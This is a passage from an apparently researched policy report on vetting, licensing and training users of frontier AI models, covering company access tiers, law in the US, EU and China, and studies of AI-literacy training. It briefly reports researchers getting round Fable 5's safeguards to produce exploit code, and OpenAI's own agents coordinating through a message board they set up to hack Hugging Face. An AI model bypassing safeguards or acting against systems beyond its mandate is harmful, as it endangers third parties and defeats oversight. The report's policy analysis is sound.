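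Even in an approved organisation, Daybreak is off until an account owner switches it on for particular staff or projects. It covers only the organisation's internal work. The hospital's own tester could use Daybreak Red, but an outside firm couldn't use its internal approval to sell tests to the hospital. OpenAI directs businesses with outside customers to a partner programme. Its partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which can build the models into services for their clients, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

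OpenAI added another step in November with *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a stronger security model. Even an organisation with Daybreak Red needs separate approval to use it. Software can normally call the model only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance, which makes a stolen key less useful.

The table compares the current tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main use | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
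| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigating attacks and checking flaws | Identity or business check; secure login |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Evidence of security work; background checks by the organisation |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Review in collaboration with the US government |
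| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | Physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and advanced research | Separate approval; staff log in through a central company system |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Finding and testing serious flaws | Approval for this model; listed internet addresses for software access |

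### Project Glasswing and access to results

Before Anthropic opened its Mythos models to applicants, it chose who could use them. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic later added roughly 150 more. The early members included some of the largest technology companies (Nolan, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its…*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to give organisations that secure critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. When it revised the Cyber Verification Program, it moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access without making them seek approval again for current models.

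Admitting a few hundred organisations leaves out most of those that need defending. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a way to help the rest without letting them steer the model directly, which Anthropic considers the greatest danger. In Claude Security, a product for business customers, Mythos 5 scans a customer's own code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it to write an attack, and a person has to approve every fix.

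This weakens the case for certifying everyone who benefits from a frontier model. A hospital that only receives a list of flaws doesn't need to know how to supervise an AI agent, although someone on its staff must be able to tell a good fix from a bad one. Carter and Butchello's lighter checks for monitored access to biological tools follow similar logic. The drawback is that the provider decides in advance what people can do, so a tester who wants to try an unusual line of attack still needs direct access to the model.

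### Access for biologists

Approval for security work doesn't carry over to other risky subjects. A tester with Specialized Access meets the same biology filters as anyone else, and Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for that field. Anthropic exempted selected users from some of its filters before it had formal tiers for security. In an older safety document, Anthropic describes vetting these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they followed its policies and how well they protected information. The security programme now uses much the same criteria.

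Some users need a more accurate filter more than they need permission to bypass it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports a change that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. These include everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Patients shouldn't need a certificate to ask them, and the improved filter solved much of the problem for these patients without any vetting. Vetting makes more sense for researchers whose work closely resembles dangerous research.

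### No course or test on using AI

For their security tiers, Anthropic and OpenAI check a user's identity, employer, purpose and account security. They sometimes ask about skill, but only in hacking. None of the tiers requires a course or exam on using AI, so a tester could meet every condition without ever having supervised an AI agent.

That omission is awkward for OpenAI, which warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks of both misuse and misalignment. (A misaligned model pursues something its user didn't want.) Checking the user's passport addresses only misuse. For misalignment, OpenAI advises customers to keep the model away from the open internet and sensitive systems, review what it does, and specify which systems it may access. It also tells organisations to begin with a small task and to name the people who will run it and review the results.

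This advice would make a reasonable syllabus, but OpenAI doesn't test whether users have learned it. The only test in its setup guide has an administrator send a harmless request, such as summarising a short security checklist, to confirm that the account's settings work. OpenAI does pay for some training through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment announced in September 2026 to help protect essential services. It offers the training as support, along with subsidised access and technical help, and Daybreak's application rules don't require it.

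OpenAI relies more on technical limits. It encourages customers to use a mode in which an automatic reviewer checks risky actions before the model carries them out. It also says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the boundaries researchers set. These measures work even when the user is tired or careless, which is an advantage over a course. But someone still has to set the boundaries correctly. If a tester lists the wrong hospital server as a permitted target, the model may act on that mistake.

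Expertise also has limits as a safeguard. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still investigating how its own AI agents had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents had set up a message board to share information about flaws they had found, which helped them break in. OpenAI's staff presumably knew far more about its models than a customer would after a short course, but that did not prevent the break-in.

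### What the companies publish

It's hard to judge how well these programmes work because the companies publish little about their decisions. Neither Anthropic's rules for the Cyber Verification Program nor OpenAI's guides to Daybreak give the number of applicants, approvals, refusals or withdrawals. The available figures on participation are mostly plans and counts of partners, which don't show what share of applicants get in. In April, OpenAI intended to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios. CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 security companies in the partnerships announced in August.

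Anthropic publishes target times for answering applications. Early in October, it aimed to answer every application within seven business days. It now aims for two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but it says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a higher one, but Defense Access won't help a tester hired to break into a hospital's network next week.

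Safeguards appear to block some honest users, but the evidence doesn't show how many. Axios reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI said that security researchers it had already vetted had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. That model completed 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, compared with 95.0% for its successor. OpenAI chose the requests, so the figures compare its models but don't measure how often safeguards block a working tester.

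Withdrawals of access are even harder to assess. OpenAI has acknowledged one mistake, a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Blue users. It apologised and asked them to verify themselves again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. It didn't say how many people lost access, or whether the fault had also let in people who should have failed the checks. The second would be more useful to know, because the scheme is meant to screen users.

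## What does the law already require of AI users?

No general AI law in the United States, the European Union or China requires users to take a course or hold a certificate before using a frontier model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted-access programmes require far more of applicants than those laws require of ordinary users. The nearest legal rules are the US government's June 2026 restriction of access to two models by nationality, an EU requirement that organisations train their staff, and a Chinese requirement that providers identify their users.

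### An executive order without a licence

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The developer and the government could choose those partners together.

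The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The disclaimer only prevents officials from using the section it appears in to justify such a requirement, and they keep any powers they have under other laws. It doesn't mention using a model, although a rule that made providers turn people away might count as a limit on distribution.

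The order's only instruction about users is that the Attorney General give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. The hospital's penetration tester does not break computer crime law because the hospital has agreed to the attack. Without that agreement, the same work would be a crime, with or without AI. Prosecutors can act only after someone has broken the law, and they do not decide who gets access to a model.

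### The ban on foreign users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that every model the company tested, including several older ones, could produce the same demonstration.

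The government learned of the report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By its own account, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

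Formally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person have the models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic would have held the licence, so a Canadian tester did not have to apply for one or pass an exam.

Anthropic would have had to check users' immigration papers as well as their passports. Under the export rules, lawful residents of the United States aren't foreign persons, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* An Indian engineer with a green card, for example, may use a controlled technology despite having a foreign passport.

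Passport checks would also have missed people who use a model through another firm's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the models might be built into their internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its software would have had to identify its foreign staff and block their access.

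### Did the government have the power?

Export law can apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in Texas, the law may treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule covers only releases of the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a chat with Fable 5 probably does not qualify, because the user sees only the model's answer, not its weights or source code.

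The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay calls the argument weak. With enough effort, someone can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes finished programs.

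Mayer Brown also cites three earlier opinions from the department's export bureau, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think the bureau lacks that power now. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person in every country.

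One customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and argued that the department had exceeded its authority. Even if the government had won, export law would be a poor basis for user certification, because it could restrict foreigners regardless of their expertise while Americans could keep using the model without any training. A rule for all users would almost certainly need a new law.

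### From nationality to a list of organisations

On 26 June, the department relaxed the ban through a second letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the terms, which exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

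Access to Mythos 5 now depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality. A Canadian at an approved company could use the model again, but an American at an unapproved one could not. The export controls had never applied to Americans, but Anthropic restored the model only to the approved organisations. The government's approach was now much like that of the companies' upper tiers, which also admit only organisations.

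The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, the public version. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the original order and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the order.

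Reddie sees the episode as part of a shift from controlling models to controlling who may use them and for what. He points out that this makes providers gatekeepers, who have to monitor users and judge their intentions while also trying to win customers.

A certificate would be easier to check than a nationality, because the issuer could give each holder a code and the provider could ask for it at login. But the provider would still need to know that the user was the person who took the exam, and every company that resells the model or builds it into a product would have to make the same check. If a rule takes effect before anyone has built such a system, the simplest way to obey it is to shut everybody out. That is a reason to give providers a year or two to prepare, as legislators often do. The 90 minutes in June don't show that providers would fail with more time.

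### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model the next day to about 20 companies.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that list. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". If OpenAI only shared the names, officials had a small registry of corporate users, but if officials could also remove names, they were effectively licensing those users. OpenAI cooperated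 but objected to making the arrangement routine, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks.

In early July, after more testing by a Commerce Department centre, OpenAI announced a general launch. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light", but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the order's text does not go that far.

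In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Its main evidence is that OpenAI agreed to a "voluntary" limit two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that OpenAI was under pressure, but this doesn't prove that officials would have punished a refusal. The think tank also reports that the administration completed its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. An organisation that wants early access therefore can't look up how to qualify as a trusted partner, and outsiders can't rule out political favouritism.

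OpenAI's partners and the organisations in Lutnick's annex got access because of who they were. The published accounts of the two episodes don't suggest that officials asked whether a partner's staff knew how to use the models safely.

### Age checks for chatbots

The American bill that would affect the most users is the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), which concerns children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with support from both parties. The original version would have required everyone who used a chatbot to have an account and prove their age with something like a government ID, since ticking a box or typing in a date of birth would not have been enough. Companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. They would also have had to keep minors away from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or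 other emotional relationships.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 30 April 2026 by 22 votes to 0. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026) said every American might soon have to prove their identity to use a chatbot. That matches the bill's original text, which the committee had replaced. The new version is still meant to make chatbots check ages, but its findings now concern AI companions instead of chatbots in general. It also allows the use of age information that a bank or the maker of a phone's operating system already holds, so some adults might not have to show a chatbot company any ID. The bill went to the full Senate on 11 May, with no date set for a vote.

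Even the original version of the bill would have done little for user certification, because an age check lets in an adult extortionist as well as the hospital's tester. It wouldn't have created a registry either, since companies could have kept the age data only as long as necessary and couldn't have shared it with anyone. To build a registry on top of the age check, lawmakers would have had to remove those privacy protections. The bill did show that requiring every user to prove something before opening a chatbot can win votes from both parties, at least when the aim is to protect children.

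The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 state legislatures. It sorts their provisions into categories that include age checks, bans on access for minors and parental consent, but it has no category for training or testing users.

### Other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act puts no duties on users. A Senate draft bill from September also focuses on companies. It would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

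At a hearing in September, Hawley also called for a law that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Such a law could affect users even if it placed no duty on them. A company that has to pay when a customer's agent hacks a hospital has a strong reason to ask who the customer is and whether they can supervise an agent. It might choose to require a certificate, or it might decide that better safeguards are cheaper and ask nothing more of users.

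The Remote Access Security Act comes closest to a rule about who may use a model, because it would extend export controls to remote access. Like the June order, it would sort people by where they come from or what they might do for a foreign power, not by what they know.

### Europe's duty to train staff

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws with a general duty about what users should know, and it puts that duty on organisations. Article 4 has applied since February 2025. As adopted, it requires companies that supply AI systems or use them at work to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

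The duty covers AI systems of every kind, so it applies to a hospital whose staff write letters with ChatGPT. It also covers other people who operate AI on the organisation's behalf, which could include an outside penetration tester. How much training is enough depends on what people already know and what they use the system for. For example, the European Commission says in its guidance that an employer whose staff write advertisements with ChatGPT should tell them about risks such as hallucination.

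This is much weaker than a licensing requirement. The same guidance states that nobody needs a certificate and that an organisation can keep an internal record of its training instead. An employee who learns nothing from the course doesn't violate the Act, and the provider doesn't have to ask whether a customer has trained anyone. The Act's definition of a user, which it calls a "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity. A nurse may therefore get training before using a frontier model at work but need none to use the same model at home. The Act's list of fines doesn't mention Article 4, so any penalty depends on national law.

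Businesses complained about even this light duty. In November 2025, the Commission proposed relieving employers of it and having governments and the Commission encourage training instead. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in revised form on 27 July 2026. Employers should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

### Competent people to oversee risky systems

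Article 26(2) of the Act is stricter but covers far fewer people. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The rule applies to the hospital's program for ranking nursing applicants but not to the penetration tester's frontier model.

The law doesn't set a course or exam for these overseers, but Article 14 gives some idea of what one should cover. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them properly. The overseer should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features,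 the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act also requires overseers to have authority, which a personal certificate can't give them. A clerk who spots an unfair ranking can do little about it if only the head of department may overrule the program.

An organisation that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Because the duty doesn't apply yet, nobody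 can measure whether Article 26(2) improves oversight.

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent of Article 26(2). Its duties fall on the companies that develop the models, even for models classed as posing systemic risk.

### China's real-identity rule

China requires identity verification on a scale that neither the US nor the EU has attempted. The rule is in the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, which took effect in January 2023, before most public chatbots were released. The definition of "deep synthesis" covers software that generates text or answers questions, as well as software that makes fake videos.

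Article 9 of the provisions requires companies that offer such services to verify their users' real identities. They can use a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the state's online identity service. Chinese phone companies have to register customers under their real names, so a login code sent to a phone can connect an account to a person without the chatbot company seeing an ID. This connection depends on the phone registration being accurate, and it can't show who is using the phone.

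An April 2023 draft of the rules for generative AI would have required providers to ask all users for their real identity. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came into force that August without this requirement, but the deep synthesis provisions still require companies to verify users. It is somewhat unclear how this applies to people who only chat in private, because the provisions explicitly require companies to refuse unverified users only when they offer a service for publishing information.

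The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company or university that builds a generative AI tool only for its own use. Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their strongest models, and someone who runs one at home doesn't have to identify themselves to anyone.

If a provider finds someone using its service for illegal activity, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires it to respond, for example by warning the user, limiting functions or closing the account. The provider must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. But Article 11 forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal data or to unlawfully keep prompts and usage records that could identify a user.

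China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, come closer to tiered access. AI-generated content normally has to carry a visible label, but a provider may supply an unlabelled version if the user asks for one and their contract makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The provider must then log who received the content and keep that record for at least six months.

The Interim Measures mention training only briefly. Article 10 requires providers to guide users towards understanding generative AI and using it lawfully. It doesn't prescribe a course or a test, and a provider can let people use its service before they have read any of the guidance.

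## Would required training make people safer users?

The proposals for user certification leave most of the syllabus open, but the mistakes a course should prevent are not hard to list. The table gives five topics, each with an example of what could go wrong at the hospital.

| Topic | Mistake it should prevent | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Checking output | Believing a false answer because it sounds confident | The tester reports a hole that doesn't exist and overlooks a real one |
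| Handling confidential data | Pasting records into a service that may keep them | Patient files leave the hospital's control |
| Limiting what an agent may do alone | Giving an agent more access than its task needs | A test knocks out a system the wards depend on |
| Recognising manipulation and dependence | Letting flattery or habit replace judgement | A manager approves a bad plan because the model praised it |
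| Knowing the law | Assuming that the model's maker answers for everything an agent does | The tester attacks a supplier's server without the supplier's consent |

Data handling and law are the easiest topics to teach because much of the material consists of rules. Oregon, for example, requires state employees to classify data before entering it into a generative AI tool, and allows them to enter only data from the first two levels. An examiner can describe a document and ask whether the employee may upload it.

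Checking output is harder to teach, because asking the model for a source, the obvious check, can mislead users. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors sometimes had the right answer before the model gave a wrong one. They kept their own answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. Wrong answers with plausible sources may be harder to spot anyway, so the citation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a course would have to teach people to check a claim against something the model didn't supply.

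None of the five topics changes what a person wants to do. A lesson on the law might stop someone who didn't realise that testing a stranger's server is a crime, but an extortionist already knows it is. An extortionist who learns to check output will waste less time on attacks that don't work, and one who learns to supervise agents can run more attacks. Even lessons meant to protect people can teach skills that are open to misuse. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutorial designed to help people resist persuasion by AI, in which learners practise producing persuasive messages about losing weight.

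### Short lessons can change habits

Fan and colleagues tested the tutorial on 274 American adults. Some took the tutorial, in which they played the part of a language model going through its training, while the others watched a video about the history of AI. A chatbot then tried to persuade both groups to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it was promoting. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the tutorial group, although the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 65%.

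Refusing a charity counts as a success in that result, but refusing every request isn't good judgement. Among the people who paid, though, those who had taken the tutorial gave more than the others to the charity and less to the chatbot that offered no reason. This suggests they were distinguishing between the requests, at least shortly after the lesson.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested 116 French pupils, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier on how language models work and fail. The pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information it needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up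 question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group.

Their final marks improved much less, to an average of 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29. Even this difference may not come entirely from the workshop. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so one group may already have been better at science. They also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

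### Suspicion is not the same as judgement

A good course should make people reject a model's wrong answers without also rejecting its right ones. Puppart and Aru (2025) measured both kinds of rejection in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian students, most of them aged 18, eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, and half of the answers were wrong. About half the students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it.

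Those students accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for students who read only a general introduction. In such a small group, that difference could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. The text seems to have made them more suspicious in general. They spent just over four minutes reading it on average, so the trial can't show what a longer course would do. Puppart and Aru also excluded five volunteers who spent less than 30 seconds on the text, and a compulsory course would probably attract many more people who barely read the material.

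In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on people looking for health information, warnings lowered trust in AI by a little under half a standard deviation but overall didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it. Participants who scored well on a test of AI knowledge did become more confident, which suggests that warnings help most when people know enough to act on them.

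More specific advice may work better. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 592 Australians without university degrees to watch an animation, look at a set of images or receive no lesson. The lessons explained which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask riskier questions, such as what a blood test result means, averaged 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 without a lesson. Their intention to ask safer questions barely differed, so the lessons did not produce the general suspicion that Puppart and Aru found. However, the study measured intentions, which are harder to follow when someone is worried about a symptom.

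Some errors come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes an experiment in which sixty adults ranked items by how useful they would be for survival, discussed their rankings with a chatbot and then revised them. Halfway through, everyone watched a general video about AI. One group then learned how to write clear prompts, while the other learned how to stop the chatbot from agreeing too readily, for example by leaving their own opinions out of their questions.

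In the second group, the chatbot became much less likely to repeat a user's wrong choice in the same position. But the users' mistakes still appeared in its advice, and neither group's final rankings became measurably more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training users may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

### Trained doctors still follow bad advice

The AI driver's licence would require an estimated five to twelve hours of study and testing. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed 20 hours of AI training, including lessons on evaluating AI output. In this 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's advice. Half the doctors were given its normal advice, and the other half were given advice with deliberate errors in three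 of the cases.

The doctors who received faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The result shows that people can pass a fairly long course and still follow bad advice. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor in the trial had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

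Showing information about the AI's reliability on screen helped similar doctors in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 participants had AI training, and half of the recommendations they saw contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy in tests and a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated its advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Providers could show these signals to all users, whether or not they hold a certificate.

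In these trials, people asked a chatbot questions or read its advice. None had participants supervise an agent that could change files or attack a network. Several also used GPT-4o, which is far behind today's frontier models. Newer models make fewer simple mistakes, so users may get less practice at catching those that remain.

### What an exam should measure

Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils to rate their own understanding and use of AI, and the ratings were unrelated to their marks on the tasks. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* found that people with higher AI literacy checked answers more, but found no reliable evidence that their knowledge protected them when a system seemed socially perceptive.

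Knowledge may even make people overconfident. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study, led by Aalto University in Finland, in which ChatGPT users generally overestimated their performance, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated it more. The study doesn't show that training causes overconfidence, but it is a reason not to rely on candidates' assessments of their own skills.

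An exam could use the method of the medical trials instead of multiple-choice questions. Candidates would work through realistic tasks with an AI model, and some of its answers would contain planted errors. The examiner would count both the errors they caught and the correct answers they rejected, because otherwise a candidate who rejected every answer would get full marks. The examiner would also need new tasks regularly, because candidates would share the old ones online.

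### Training rules at work

Australia requires all staff of national government agencies to complete training in responsible AI within 12 months, according to the professional body ACS (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for staff training on AI* offers a 20 to 30 minute module on how generative AI works, how to verify its output and how to protect sensitive information. The module doesn't include instructions for specific products, so an employee could complete it without learning how to restrict an agent.

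By July 2026, more than 100,000 of almost 200,000 Australian public servants had completed the mandatory training, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). In its guidance, the agency asks officials to monitor completion rates, but these rates don't show whether people make fewer mistakes.

Training rules vary among American states. Oregon requires users of generative AI to take a course on security and ethics. New Jersey comes closer to making training a condition of access. It tells employees to begin a course before they use the state's AI assistant, and the course directs them to the tool, but they don't have to finish the course first. California has a narrower rule for officials who handle purchasing at its agencies. The California Department of Technology's *Comprehensive GenAI Training Guide* (2026) says they must learn to identify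 purchases that involve generative AI and judge the risks.

New York has published some results, but they describe how employees felt. Government Technology reported that 1,200 state employees took part in a pilot, 87% of whom had no previous training. Their confidence in using AI rose by 36%, and the state is now expanding the programme to more than 100,000 people. Greater confidence is good if employees' skills improved as much, but it could lead to more mistakes if they didn't. New York could test this by training departments in random order and comparing error rates and data leaks in the trained departments with those in departments still waiting.

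The Pentagon opened its AI platform, GenAI.mil, to almost its entire workforce before releasing comprehensive guides or formal training, according to DefenseScoop's sources. It offers free training to all employees. More than 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, according to the Chief Digital and AI Office's *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026). A compulsory course would have delayed many of those users, but the figures can't show whether it would have prevented any accidents.

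### Phishing training

Employers have much longer experience with training against phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password or get into a network. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an unusually large test in which researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of the university's health system. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course fell for the emails about as often as those who had completed it many months earlier.

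This finding is narrower than the headline suggests, because it compares recent training with older training. If the course had a lasting effect, both groups would have benefited and the comparison wouldn't have shown it. The result does cast doubt on the value of a yearly refresher. If AI training works the same way, making users repeat the course every year to keep their certificate would achieve little.

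The researchers also tested lessons that appeared immediately after an employee fell for a simulated phishing email. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports that this training reduced failures by just 1.7% over eight months. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fall for later emails, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, but very few people completed one, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. A licensing rule could force everyone to finish the lesson, but it couldn't make them pay attention.

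Phishing differs from ordinary AI use because the email arrives while its reader is busy with something else. Someone who asks a model a question is expecting an answer and may have time to check it. Agents are more like email, because their requests can interrupt other work. If the tester's agent asks for permission forty times a day, the tester may start approving requests without reading them, whatever the course taught.

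### Driving lessons and staged licences

Some programmes for young drivers teach them before they drive, while others limit what new drivers may do. Roberts and Kwan (2001) reviewed trials of the first kind in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* and found no evidence that the courses reduced crashes. The courses also led teenagers to get their licences earlier, which put more inexperienced drivers on the road. TRL's *Novice drivers*, a British evidence review, identifies youth and inexperience as the main causes of new drivers' crashes, which a classroom course does little to change.

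An AI certificate could have a similar side effect. A cautious employee who has only used a chatbot might take a short course, feel qualified and let an agent work freely on the company's files.

Graduated driver licensing has a better record. New drivers start with restrictions, such as supervised driving or a ban on driving at night, and gain privileges in stages. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, reviewed 34 studies found in searches up to 2009. Crash rates fell in every place studied. In the five studies with relevant figures for 16-year-olds, overall crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, and crashes that caused injuries by a median of 21%.

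Those rates count all 16-year-olds, including those who don't drive, so part of the fall may come from teenagers driving less, although crashes per licensed driver generally fell too. It is unclear from the review which restrictions helped most, but stricter schemes appeared to prevent more deaths.

Restrictions on new drivers may work even without making them better drivers, which is encouraging for AI. A staged scheme could prevent some accidents by keeping beginners away from the most dangerous tasks. Nobody knows how large the benefit would be, since a teenager's risk on the road depends partly on age and an AI agent's mistakes depend partly on the model.

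### The American drone test

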